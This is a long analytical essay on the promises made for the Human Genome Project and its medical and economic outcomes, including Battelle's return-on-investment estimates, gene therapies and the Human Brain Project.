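Collins thought it fair to say that all six had come true, with some caveats. These predictions were much safer than the one about John's test results. Researchers had already isolated more than 100 disease genes by the time of the lecture, so a dozen tests was a modest prediction. The ban depended on Congress, which passed one in 2008, and unequal access is not a benefit. The prediction about primary care is the doubtful one, since Collins admitted in the same article that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

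He had made a bolder forecast in 2000, that people would see "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Joyner and Paneth quoted this in 2019, a year before the 20 years were up, and saw no such transformation.

### President Clinton's four diseases

The best-known promise had no date. In *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, Clinton (2000) told his White House audience that "in coming years" doctors would increasingly be able to cure illnesses such as cancer, diabetes, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's "by attacking their genetic roots". He said it was conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as the name of a constellation. He also joked that Tony Blair's baby son had just gained about 25 years of life expectancy.

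Collins later wrote that Clinton had wisely given no dates for his predictions. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* defended both men on similar grounds, noting that neither Clinton nor the researchers had promised magical cures by 2010. This is true, but leaving out the date protected the speakers more than the listeners, since someone with Parkinson's disease who heard "in coming years" could reasonably have hoped to benefit.

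More than 25 years after Clinton's forecast, doctors still cannot cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or the common forms of diabetes by attacking their genetic roots. The newest Alzheimer's drugs only slow the decline somewhat. The forecast was an overpromise because in 2000 researchers had identified few of the genetic roots of these diseases and had no way of attacking most of them. It could still come true, since Clinton set no deadline.

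Clinton did offer some evidence on cancer. He said that patients with some forms of leukaemia and breast cancer were already in trials of drugs that "precisely target the faulty genes". He named no drugs, but the leukaemia drug was almost certainly Gleevec.

### Where Gleevec came from

Gleevec (imatinib) treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. American regulators approved it in May 2001, three months after scientists published the draft genome, and many people credited it to genomics. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025), a study of British science policy, calls it a "poster child" for cancer genomics, and in 2010 Collins listed it among his examples of success.

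Research on the drug's target began long before the genome project. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cells of patients with this leukaemia. Janet Rowley, a geneticist in Chicago, showed in 1973 that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces. In the 1980s other groups discovered that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that the joined gene makes an enzyme that never switches off. By 1990 researchers had shown in mice that the joined gene could cause leukaemia. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy then developed a compound that blocked the enzyme, and doctors began testing it in patients in 1998.

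Gleevec was a good reason to think that drugs aimed at genetic faults could work, but it is poor evidence for the value of a complete sequence, because its developers did not have one. It was also an unusually simple case, since nearly every patient with the disease has the same fault. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab, another of Collins's examples, had already won approval in 1998, according to *Translational Research in the Era of Precision Medicine*.

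### Why common diseases disappointed

Geneticists had long known that heart disease and many cancers run in families, and they expected to trace much of the risk to a fairly small number of variants, each common in the population. This common disease–common variant hypothesis had some basis, since by the early 1990s researchers had linked one common version of the APOE gene to a much higher risk of Alzheimer's disease. Sturdy explains that earlier attempts to find more such variants had failed because the available maps of human variation were too coarse. The genome project and its successors were meant to supply better maps.

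With those maps, researchers could carry out a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. They collect DNA from thousands of people with a disease, the cases, and thousands of others, the controls. A chip reads each person's DNA at several hundred thousand places where people often differ by one letter, and the researchers compare how often each letter turns up in the two groups. Because people inherit DNA in blocks, a letter the chip reads can serve as a marker for a nearby letter that affects the disease. A GWAS therefore points to a region of the genome, or locus, and researchers still have to work out which gene in the region matters.

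With half a million comparisons, about 25,000 would look significant by chance under the usual one-in-20 standard, so geneticists set a much stricter one. Suppose that one letter accounts for 30 per cent of the copies in 3,000 controls and 35 per cent in 2,000 cases. The finding is almost certainly real, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in two million comparisons. But a patient learns almost nothing from it. The odds ratio is (0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.30/0.70), or about 1.26, so each copy of the letter raises the odds of disease by only about a quarter. If the disease normally affects 1 per cent of people, one extra copy raises a person's risk to about 1.26 per cent.

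An early success looked much more promising. In 2005 researchers linked age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in older people, to a variant in the gene for complement factor H. Collins stressed in *A genome story* (2010) that nobody had suspected this gene. The effect was so large that the researchers needed only 96 patients and 50 controls to find it. If other common diseases had worked the same way, small studies would soon have found their main variants.

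The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of more than 50 British research groups, ran a much larger test. They compared about 2,000 patients with about 3,000 controls for each of seven diseases: bipolar disorder, coronary artery disease, Crohn's disease, high blood pressure, rheumatoid arthritis and the two main types of diabetes. In June 2007 they reported 24 loci. Nine were for Crohn's disease and seven for type 1 diabetes, but only one was for coronary artery disease and none were for high blood pressure.

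The journal *Science* hailed GWAS as the breakthrough of the year, and the method had clearly worked. But the consortium itself, quoted by Sturdy, warned that the effects were modest and that even these estimates were probably too high. Strict thresholds often lead to such overestimates, because a weak variant is more likely to pass if chance has exaggerated its effect in the sample. The researchers saw limited potential for using the variants, singly or together, to make clinically useful predictions.

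They had designed the study to detect variants with a frequency of at least 5 per cent. Perhaps the rest of the risk lay in rarer variants with larger effects. In 2010 another British consortium, UK10K, set out to sequence the DNA of nearly 10,000 people to look for these. Its members reported in 2015 that they had found no evidence of low-frequency variants with large effects on the traits they studied, and concluded that sequencing a few thousand people would yield few "quick wins". The project was too small to rule out very rare variants, but each of those could account for disease in only a few people.

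Collins predicted in 2010 that sequencing would find rare variants with larger effects, and that genetic prediction would probably improve within five years. In the same passage he forecast that sequencing a genome would cost less than $1,000 in three to five years. By about 2015 it cost roughly $1,000. As in 1999, his technical forecast was much more accurate than his medical one.

Researchers can also add many small effects together in a polygenic score, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where x is the number of copies a person has of each variant (0, 1 or 2) and β is the logarithm of the factor by which each copy multiplies the odds of disease. The score is of limited use because almost everyone has a mixture of helpful and harmful variants. If there were 100 independent variants, each with a frequency of 50 per cent, and every copy raised the odds of disease by 5 per cent, the average person would have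 100 of the 200 possible copies. Someone would need about 115 to have double that person's odds, and only about one person in 50 would have that many. More than nine in ten of the people who developed the disease would come from outside this high-risk group.

BioEdge's *A decade later, human genome yields little success for medicine* cites a test of such a score for heart disease as an example of the limits of genomic medicine. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston collected 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease or its risk factors, and used them to calculate scores for about 19,000 healthy women. Over the next 12 years or so, 777 of the women had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. Asking the women about their family history helped predict which of them would have one, but the genetic score did not help once the researchers had allowed for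 cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and other ordinary risk factors.

Scores have improved since then. In 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues used more than six million variants to identify the 8 per cent of people with at least three times the usual risk of coronary artery disease. John's figure was 2.5, so Collins's estimate for heart disease was close, though he had attributed the extra risk to just two genes. The usefulness of such scores is less clear. Joyner and Paneth objected that they add little to traditional ways of predicting heart disease, and Sturdy wrote in 2025 that the dominant view was still that their medical value is low. Evans argued that even people at half the average risk of a common disease are quite likely to get it, and that the advice on diet, exercise and smoking is the same for everyone.

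### Diagnoses, tumours and drug targets

Sequencing has been much more useful for rare diseases, because a single fault usually has a large effect. Several laboratories spent years and, by Collins's estimate, $50 million looking for the cystic fibrosis gene before they found it in 1989. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could do the same in a few days. MIT Technology Review's *A Decade of Genomics* reported that the number of single-gene faults known to cause disease had risen from 100 to nearly 3,000.

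The best numbers on diagnosis come from a British project, Deciphering Developmental Disorders, which helped turn British policy towards rare disease. According to Sturdy, by 2016 its researchers had analysed the DNA of 12,000 children with severe disorders that doctors had been unable to identify. They found a genetic diagnosis for about 40 per cent and described more than 30 new conditions. A diagnosis can end years of tests and help parents understand the risk to future children. But it seldom leads to a treatment, and Sturdy found that better outcomes remained "more a matter of promise than actuality" for most rare diseases. Joyner and Paneth accepted that sequencing had improved the assessment of many patients, but added that laboratories often had to reclassify variants they had first thought harmful.

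The results for cancer are mixed. Collins described Beverly Sotir, a non-smoker with advanced lung cancer whose tumours kept growing during standard chemotherapy. Doctors in Boston found a particular genetic change in her tumour and put her on a trial of a new drug, crizotinib. Within six months some of the tumours had shrunk by more than half and others had disappeared. About three-quarters of patients with similar tumours responded, but such patients made up only about 5 per cent of people with lung cancer.

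Choosing treatment by sequencing every tumour has been less successful. Joyner and Paneth cited a randomised trial in which patients whose doctors matched drugs to their tumour's genes did no better than patients on conventional treatment. They added that tumours contain several populations of cells and adapt to treatment, so a drug aimed at one genetic fault may not work for long. The trial suggests that doctors cannot simply sequence any tumour and expect to find a drug that works, but it does not count against drugs like crizotinib, which have evidence behind them for a particular type of tumour and genetic fault.

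Genetic tests can also guide the use of ordinary medicines. Evans gave the example of abacavir, an HIV drug that doctors could now prescribe more precisely. But Joyner and Paneth reported that genetic testing showed no benefit in trials on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to get right.

Drug companies may have gained more from GWAS than patients have gained from personal risk scores. Many experimental drugs fail because their target has little influence on the disease. If people born with a more or less active version of the target's gene get the disease at a different rate, that natural experiment suggests the target matters. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated that drug programmes with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as programmes without it. That is a substantial advantage in an industry where most candidates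 fail, though the evidence is observational and companies may also know more about genetically supported targets for other reasons.

Joyner and Paneth had argued five years earlier that GWAS had not filled the industry's pipeline, noting that the clues leading to PCSK9 inhibitors, a class of cholesterol drugs, came from rare families. That is a fair criticism of GWAS but a weaker one of the genome project, whose maps and sequence were designed to speed up the search for genes in such families.

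### Sickle cell disease, from 1949 to gene editing

In 1949 the chemist Linus Pauling and his colleagues showed that people with sickle cell disease have an abnormal form of haemoglobin. The abnormal haemoglobin sticks together and bends red blood cells into a sickle shape, and these cells block small blood vessels and cause severe pain. By 1957 Vernon Ingram, a biochemist in Cambridge, had traced the abnormality to a change in a single building block of the protein.

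In 1948 Janet Watson, a paediatrician in New York, noticed that newborn babies with sickle cell disease had few sickled cells. She suggested that they were protected by fetal haemoglobin, a form that babies make before birth and largely stop making in their first year. A few people keep making it as adults, and those who also inherit sickle cell disease tend to have a mild case. Researchers therefore wanted to switch fetal haemoglobin back on as a treatment, but for decades they did not know what switched it off.

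A GWAS helped answer this. In 2007 and 2008 two groups looked for variants associated with high levels of fetal haemoglobin, one of them in more than 4,000 Sardinians. Both found an association in BCL11A, a gene that researchers had not previously connected with haemoglobin. Laboratory experiments then showed that its protein shuts down fetal haemoglobin production. In 2013 researchers discovered that the variants lay in a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A in developing red blood cells. Disabling that stretch might reduce the gene's activity in those cells without affecting it elsewhere in the body, where it is also needed.

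To treat a patient with Casgevy, doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, technicians cut a stretch of the cells' DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the patient has chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells. British regulators approved the treatment in November 2023, and American regulators approved it a month later. Of the 31 trial patients whom researchers had followed long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

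The edit raises fetal haemoglobin far more than the natural variants in BCL11A, which raise it only moderately. A weak signal in a GWAS can therefore lead to a powerful treatment, which counters critics who dismiss small effects altogether. Genomics deserves only part of the credit, however. CRISPR came from research on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and the idea of using fetal haemoglobin came from studying babies' blood. The treatment arrived about 16 years after the GWAS finding and 74 years after Pauling's.

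Few patients are likely to receive it soon. It costs $2.2 million in the United States, not including weeks of hospital care, and most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where very few hospitals could provide it.

Other gene therapies have similar problems. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) compares the hopes of 2000 with the treatments that followed. The United States approved its first gene therapy in 2017, for a form of leukaemia. By 2023, one count had reached 22 approved products, and a broader count that included other cell and RNA therapies had passed 100. The study points to prohibitive prices and uncertainty about how long the benefits last. Gene therapy for haemophilia, for instance, works for at least several years, but its exact effect may be unpredictable. The study also examined 176 British and American newspaper articles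 from 2020 to 2023 and found very little criticism.

In the 1990s, researchers identified the genes targeted by two of the best-known gene therapies, Zolgensma for a muscle-wasting disease and Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness. As with Gleevec, nobody needed the finished genome sequence to find the target. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia achieved a remarkable result in a single patient, a baby they treated with a gene-editing drug that they and their colleagues had designed for his particular mutation in about six months.

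### The tenth-anniversary dispute

Many of these gains were still to come in June 2010, ten years after the White House announcement. Nicholas Wade marked the anniversary with a front-page New York Times article about how few new cures the genome had yielded. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Human Genome, a Decade Later* (2010), he argued that the project had not yet delivered on its promise to find the root causes of many common diseases because the genome was more complex than many scientists had imagined.

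Evans thought scientists and the public were both arguing about the wrong thing. Scientists were presenting isolated advances as a revolution, and the public was impatient for the medicine it believed it had been promised. He considered the project well worth its cost, but expected its benefits to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He also warned that scientists who oversold short-term benefits would damage legitimate research when those benefits did not appear. He believed the promise of better medical care had driven the project's funding. The early budget records only partly support this, because the funding did not depend on the more extravagant versions of that promise.

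Collins replied with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people invariably overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. He admitted that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest, but said the promise of a revolution remained quite real. He had some grounds for patience. The cost of sequencing had fallen about 14,000-fold in ten years, and in 2010 the BCL11A finding had yet to lead to an approved treatment.

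The law can excuse almost any disappointment, because it doesn't define when the long term begins. Collins hoped for a growing list of health benefits "over the next one or two decades—or however long it takes". The law also doesn't explain why Collins, a leading scientist who knew that people overestimate short-term effects, would describe a patient like John for a date only 11 years away. He was more cautious in 2001, when he wrote that medical breakthroughs would always come more slowly than people wished, but in the same paragraph he found it hard to imagine that genomics would not "soon" reveal the hereditary factors in heart disease, cancer, diabetes and mental illness.

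Later critics looked for the benefits in national statistics. Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017), in *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland, and found no sign that either improved faster after the project ended. Joyner and Paneth also found no effect on life expectancy or any other measure of public health, and argued that genomics had drawn attention and money away from problems such as obesity and opioid addiction.

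These statistics are a fair test of Clinton's claim, since a revolution in the treatment of most diseases should show up in them. They are much weaker evidence of whether the project was worthwhile, even leaving aside its economic return. Curing every child with a very rare disease would barely change a country's life expectancy, and nobody knows what the trends would have been without the project. Emmert-Streib and colleagues themselves compared the project to a hammer, and argued that it deserved no credit for what other researchers made with it. If they are right, life expectancy seems a poor way to judge the project.

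Collins continued to make dated promises. In *Precision Medicine in 2030*, Denny and Collins (2021) set out seven ways to transform healthcare and wrote that precision medicine, which tailors care to a person's genes, environment and lifestyle, would "continue to transform" healthcare over the coming decade. Two years earlier, Joyner and Paneth had argued that the transformation had not begun.

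## How the economic return on the genome project was calculated

Less than a year after the tenth-anniversary dispute over missing cures, Battelle, a research organisation in Columbus, Ohio, published *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011). It calculated that every dollar the US government had invested in the project had helped to generate $141 in the American economy. This gave the project's supporters a much simpler measure of success. Francis Collins told The Scientist that it was "a pretty amazing return on investment". ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, restated the figure as a return of 14,000 per cent, as if the government had made a profit.

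NIH and the Department of Energy spent $3.8 billion on the project, or $5.6 billion at 2010 prices. Battelle estimated that the project, later federal genomics research and the American genomics industry together generated $796 billion of output from 1988 to 2010, also at 2010 prices. Dividing the output by the project's cost gives 141.

The Life Technologies Foundation paid for the report, and two of the foundation's staff contributed to its scope and direction. The foundation's parent company, Life Technologies, sold DNA sequencing machines, so it stood to gain from more public spending on genomics.

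### What went into the $796 billion

Battelle counted six kinds of business: genetic testing, bioinformatics, laboratory instruments, biological and diagnostic products, genomics research companies, and drug makers. For the first five, it compiled a list of genomics firms and looked up how many people they had employed each year since 1993. For drug makers, it counted a share of their research spending, which it assumed had risen in a straight line from 3 per cent to 20 per cent by 2010. The rise starts in 2004 in the report's text but in 2000 in its figures. The 20 per cent was fairly cautious, since Battelle's source put personalised medicine at between 12 and 50 per cent of the companies' research pipelines.

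The total has three parts, in billions of 2010 dollars:

| Source | Direct output | Total with knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Genome project, 1988–2003 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Later federal genomics research, 2004–2010 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| Genomics industry, 1993–2010 | 252.0 | 757.9 |
| All three | 264.8 | 796.3 |

The industry accounts for 95 per cent of the total, so the ratio depends almost entirely on crediting the project with all of that industry's business. Battelle justified this mainly with interviews with leaders in the field, one of whom said that without the project "the industry would not exist". These leaders knew the technology well, but they were describing the origins of their own field.

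Battelle tried to include only firms whose products the sequencing work had influenced. This is a much weaker condition than requiring that the firms owe their existence to that work, and Battelle acknowledged that some of them were older than the project. It counted 15,254 jobs in 1993, only three years after the project officially began. That was about two-fifths of its count for 2010, and nearly 10,000 of the 1993 jobs were in instruments.

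### How an input-output model works

An input-output model starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Battelle used a commercial model called IMPLAN, which divides the American economy into more than 420 industries. When a company sells a sequencing machine, the sale is the direct effect. The indirect effects are the company's purchases of parts and its suppliers' purchases of materials. Workers at all these firms then spend their wages on rent and groceries, which is the induced effect.

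Suppose each dollar of sales leads to about 67 cents of further purchases within the country, and each dollar of those purchases leads to another 67 cents. The total is 1 + 0.67 + 0.67² + …, or about $3. The full model does this calculation for every industry at once. If d is the list of direct sales and A is the table of purchases per dollar of sales, total output is x = d + Ax, or x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. Battelle's overall multiplier was 3.01, so about two-thirds of the $796 billion comes from further purchases rather than direct sales.

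Output counts some of the same value more than once. If a company buys parts for $40 and uses them to make a machine it sells for $100, output includes both sales and comes to $140, although the machine is worth only $100. Economists usually avoid this by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms and corresponds to its contribution to GDP. In its update two years later, Battelle (2013) reported total output of $965 billion but value added of only $462 billion.

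Both figures include the wages that companies paid, so neither is profit. They are also poor measures of public benefit. A genetic test that saves a life adds as much to them as a useless test sold at the same price, and a sequence that scientists download for free adds nothing. The benefit to patients could therefore be larger or smaller than the economic impact.

The top row of the table shows why economic impact is not evidence of success either. Battelle treated the project's budget as ordinary spending on scientific research, with a multiplier of 2.98. The model would have produced the same $16.8 billion if the laboratories had spent the same money without sequencing a single gene. With a similar multiplier, the $2 billion the government spent on the Superconducting Super Collider before cancelling it would count as about $6 billion of economic impact.

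### How much would have been missing without the project

Suppose that nine-tenths of the output in Battelle's total would have appeared anyway, because other researchers and companies would have developed the same technology. Then only the remaining tenth is due to the project, and the return is 14 to 1 instead of 140 to 1.

The tenth is an invented figure, but a plausible one. If the genomics industry had grown in exactly the same way without the project, only a year later, then by the end of 2010 it would have missed its last and largest year of output, worth $63.5 billion. That is about 8 per cent of the industry's total, and it gives a ratio of roughly 11 to 1. A longer delay would give a higher ratio, and if the industry would never have existed without the project, most of the 141 to 1 ratio stands. Celera's entry in 1998 suggests that private investors would eventually have paid for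 sequencing, though Celera also used the public project's data.

The government could also have spent the money on other research. Battelle's method would have given almost any laboratory research a ratio of about 3 to 1 from the spending alone, which cuts the genome project's advantage from 14 to 11. If the other research had also helped companies generate $7 of output for each dollar, its ratio would be 10 to 1 and the advantage would fall to 4. In general, the advantage is aR − r, where R is the published ratio, a is the share of the output that depended on the project, and r is the ratio for the best alternative. Battelle in effect set a to 1 and r to 0. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either. In this example, the genome project would have been the worse choice if r were above 14.

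Martin Grueber, one of the report's authors, told *Nature* that there were always opportunity costs and that the money could have paid for lower taxes, but "we weren't getting engaged in that discussion".

### The critics and the 2013 update

Grueber was responding to economists whom Drake interviewed for *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, a news report that *Nature* published the week the estimate came out. Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University thought that Battelle had done a conventional study reasonably well, but that the approach made little economic sense. He said Battelle had counted the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit, when they were a cost of the project. He did not doubt the project's importance, and expected its real benefits to be staggering but much harder to measure.

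Greg Lucier, the chief executive of Life Technologies, replied that the method was "actually pretty conservative". Some of the inputs were, such as the drug makers' share, but that does not address Weinberg's objection. Grueber defended the input-output model as the best way to get a big-picture sense of the project's effects. Battelle had written in the report that economic impact might not be the best measure of a public programme and should rarely be the only one.

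Other critics pointed out that Battelle counted costs only to 2003 but benefits to 2010, and that it left out what other countries spent. The 2013 update dealt with the first complaint. It extended the period to 2012 and gave two ratios, 178 to 1 for the genome project's budget alone and 65 to 1 for all federal spending on related research, which came to $14.5 billion at 2012 prices.

Battelle also changed its method. In 2011 it had modelled federal research, the drug makers and the other companies separately, which it later thought might have overstated the knock-on effects. For example, a sequencing machine that a federal laboratory bought could count both as the laboratory's purchase and as the manufacturer's sale. In 2013 Battelle modelled all three together, and the multiplier fell to 2.90. It also changed its inflation adjustment, which pushed the ratio up. The project's cost fell from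 $5.6 billion at 2010 prices to $5.4 billion at 2012 prices, even though prices had risen in between. With the old cost, the first ratio would have been 171 at most.

Members of United for Medical Research, a coalition that campaigns for steady increases in the NIH budget, paid for the update, with an extra contribution from Life Technologies. Congress had recently imposed across-the-board spending cuts, and Fierce Biotech's *Genomics industry contributed $1 trillion to U.S. economy in last 25 years* described the report as a likely tactic to protect research funding. According to The Scientist, many analysts still objected that the report ignored other investment in genomics and so gave the government too much credit.

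Grueber returned to the subject in a later report for the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG). *The Economic Impact and Functional Applications of Human Genetics and Genomics* (Tripp and Grueber, 2021) put the field's total output at $265 billion for 2019, against $3.3 billion of federal spending. Dividing output by spending, as in 2011, would have given a return of about 80 to 1. But the summary published by ASHG (2021) gives a return of only 4.75 to 1, because it compares the spending with the $15.5 billion that the government received in taxes. This is a more sensible definition of a return to the government, although it still includes taxes that people would otherwise have paid in other jobs. Jorde told the society's members that the report was a new tool for advocating more public funding.

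The calculated return varies enormously depending on which figure is divided by which. In the table, the ratios for value added and direct taxes come from dividing Battelle's figures, and the others are as published.

| Gain | Federal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1988–2010 | Genome project | 141 |
| Total output, 1988–2012 | Genome project | 178 |
| Total output, 1988–2012 | All related research | 65 |
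| Value added, 1988–2012 | All related research | 32 |
| Direct federal taxes, 1988–2010 | All related research | 1.01 |
| Federal taxes including knock-on effects, 2019 | Human genetics research, 2019 | 4.75 |

### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Battelle could not compare the American economy with one that had no genome project. The economist Heidi Williams studied a narrower question that allowed a comparison. Her paper *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010) examined whether Celera's restrictions on its data had held back later research.

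When Celera published its draft in 2001, it alone had sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the economist Heidi Williams's data. Academics could use these sequences for free if they did not commercialise the results. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access to Celera's data, and anyone who developed a product from it had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

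Williams first compared Celera's genes with others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. But the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera may have been left with less interesting ones. When she adjusted for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

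Her other two tests avoid much of this problem. In one, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once the restrictions ended. In the other, she compared only Celera's genes, 1,047 of which became free in 2002 and 635 in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar interest beforehand. Annual publications on the later group soon caught up, but knowledge of what those genes did stayed about a year behind. Across the tests, she estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

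This is good evidence for the public project's policy of releasing its data within 24 hours. It doesn't show what the whole project was worth, or even whether Celera did more harm than good, since its competition may have made the public project finish sooner. Williams said she had not tried to judge this.

The result may not apply to other kinds of intellectual property either. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later research. The results may differ because a patent makes the sequence public, while Celera charged companies to use its data.

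### From the genome to the brain

Barry Bozeman, a policy analyst at the University of Georgia, told *Nature* in 2011 that people who already wanted to expand such programmes would find Battelle's report a useful tool. In his February 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama said that every dollar spent on mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy. In the next sentence of the text that AIP published, he said that scientists were now mapping the brain "to unlock the answers to Alzheimer's".

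On 2 April 2013, President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to develop tools for studying the brain. In *Remarks on Science and Technology* (Obama, 2013), he repeated the claimed return on the genome project as "$1 of investment, $140 in return" and then introduced the initiative as "the next great American project". He asked his audience to imagine families who no longer had to watch a relative decline with Parkinson's disease, and millions of Americans finding jobs in new fields. The White House's *Fact Sheet* opened with the $140 claim and proposed about $100 million for the first year. It said the initiative ultimately aimed to help researchers find ways to treat, cure and even prevent brain disorders.

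Obama used the genome project's estimated return of $140 per dollar as a reason to fund the brain research initiative, which made sense only if listeners expected a similar return. He did not say that this would happen, and he admitted that investments in science do not always pay off and that nobody could predict the next big thing. For the initiative's first $100 million to return 140 to 1 by Battelle's method, companies would have to make more than $4.5 billion in direct sales that Battelle could credit to that funding. The genome estimate did not make this likely, since it covered only one programme, which Battelle had studied because it was already famous for succeeding. Obama therefore overpromised by implying a similar return, even though he hedged.

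When Obama launched a precision medicine programme in January 2015, he used the $140 figure again, this time attributing it to "one study", according to the White House transcript. Levitan (2015), in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers*, objected that the figure was out of date and that the 2013 update had reduced it to $66. That was only half right, because the same update had raised the ratio for the genome project alone to 178. Levitan's better objection was that the years counted for costs did not match those counted for benefits, a problem Battelle had tried to correct 19 months before the speech.

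## The Human Brain Project

In January 2013, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project for one of two research prizes worth €1 billion each. Its founder, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had said that a human brain could be built in a computer within ten years. The project ended in September 2023 without building one. By then it had different leaders and had received about 60 per cent of the €1 billion. Its main product was EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, software and computing services that thousands of researchers use.

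### Markram's talk and the written proposal

Since 2005 Markram had run EPFL's Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to model a small part of a rodent's brain cell by cell. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at a TED conference, Markram (2009) said that it was not impossible to build a brain and that "we can do it within 10 years". If his team succeeded, he said, they would send a hologram to talk to the conference. He also thought they could find "very concrete solutions" for treating mental disorders, which he said affected two billion people.

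A few months later an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. Markram accused him of "mass deception" and called his paper a hoax, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* He objected that IBM's model neurons were far simpler than real ones. So Markram knew that a claim to have simulated a brain means little without the right biological detail.

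The written proposal for the European project was more careful. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), a review that five experts wrote for the Commission, quotes its aim. The applicants wanted to build "an integrated ICT infrastructure", meaning shared computing and communications technology, for a worldwide research effort, and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". That statement gave no date for the emulation, and "ultimately" could have meant long after the funding ended.

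Markram gave both modest and ambitious descriptions of the project. In 2011 he told an interviewer that he was building a facility for making brain models, and that the result would be far more boring than the public hoped. But Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that he also said the European project would be able to simulate a human brain at the cellular level within a decade.

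The Commission paid for the project through a programme for future technologies, which helps explain why the proposal emphasised computing. Most people heard about a grander plan. Prospect's *Neuroscience's grand project* (2013) described modelling a brain on a supercomputer, and the hope that such work would prevent or cure diseases from autism to Alzheimer's. Someone who had followed only the news would have expected a simulated brain, while an official who had read the proposal might have been content with good databases and computers.

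It is hard to tell whether the ten-year claim won the prize. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, told Scientific American he was not sure it would have got the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". However, the other winner was a project to find uses for graphene, a form of carbon, and a later article in Prospect described that project as a very safe choice. An extravagant promise was therefore not essential to win. The brain project may still have needed one, since a plan for databases alone would have looked much less exciting than its competitors.

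### Who paid, and how much

The €1 billion was the planned funding for ten years. The European Union meant to provide only half of it, and national research agencies and other sponsors were supposed to provide the rest. The table compares the plan reported by Prospect with the final amounts in Scientific American, in millions of euros. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Source | Planned | Received | Share of plan |
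|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 500 | 406 | 81% |
| National agencies, partners and other sponsors | 500 | 201 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 607 | 61% |

Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding. This seems to be a mistake, because the Human Brain Project's brochure *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) states that the total includes contributions from partners.

The shortfall was foreseeable by March 2015, when Research Professional News reported that the project faced financial pressure from reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and the reluctance of national agencies to join. Europe therefore spent less than the billion euros that people cite when they complain that the project never simulated a brain. But the €393 million shortfall does not explain that failure, because scientists did not know enough about the brain to build the simulation.

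### What a detailed simulation needs

Markram told his TED audience that simulating the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, took "only a handful of equations" and a very big computer. He was right about the equations. The basic one, which two Cambridge scientists worked out in the 1950s, describes the voltage across a small patch of a neuron's membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g₁(V − E₁) − g₂(V − E₂) − …

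V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. Each g measures how easily one kind of ion, such as sodium or potassium, passes through the membrane, and E is the voltage at which that ion has no net flow. The values of g change with the voltage, so they need their own equations. To model a whole neuron, researchers divide its branches into short segments and solve the equations for each one, many thousands of times per simulated second.

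Computing power was a serious obstacle, but perhaps not an insurmountable one. By Markram's figures, simulating one neuron took the power of a laptop, and simulating a column of neocortex took 10,000 laptops, which IBM could fit into a machine the size of a refrigerator. The human neocortex has about a million columns. If computers had doubled in power every year for ten years, they would have become about 1,000 times faster, and Markram would still have needed 1,000 refrigerator-sized machines. That would have been extremely expensive, but conceivable for a rich enough sponsor.

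The biological data were harder to buy. Modellers first need to know what types of neuron exist, and the shape and behaviour of each. In 15 years of experiments, Markram's team had built digital models of tens of thousands of neurons. The neurons came mostly from rodents, because scientists can rarely study living human neurons except in tissue that surgeons have removed. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, and nobody had a complete list of the types.

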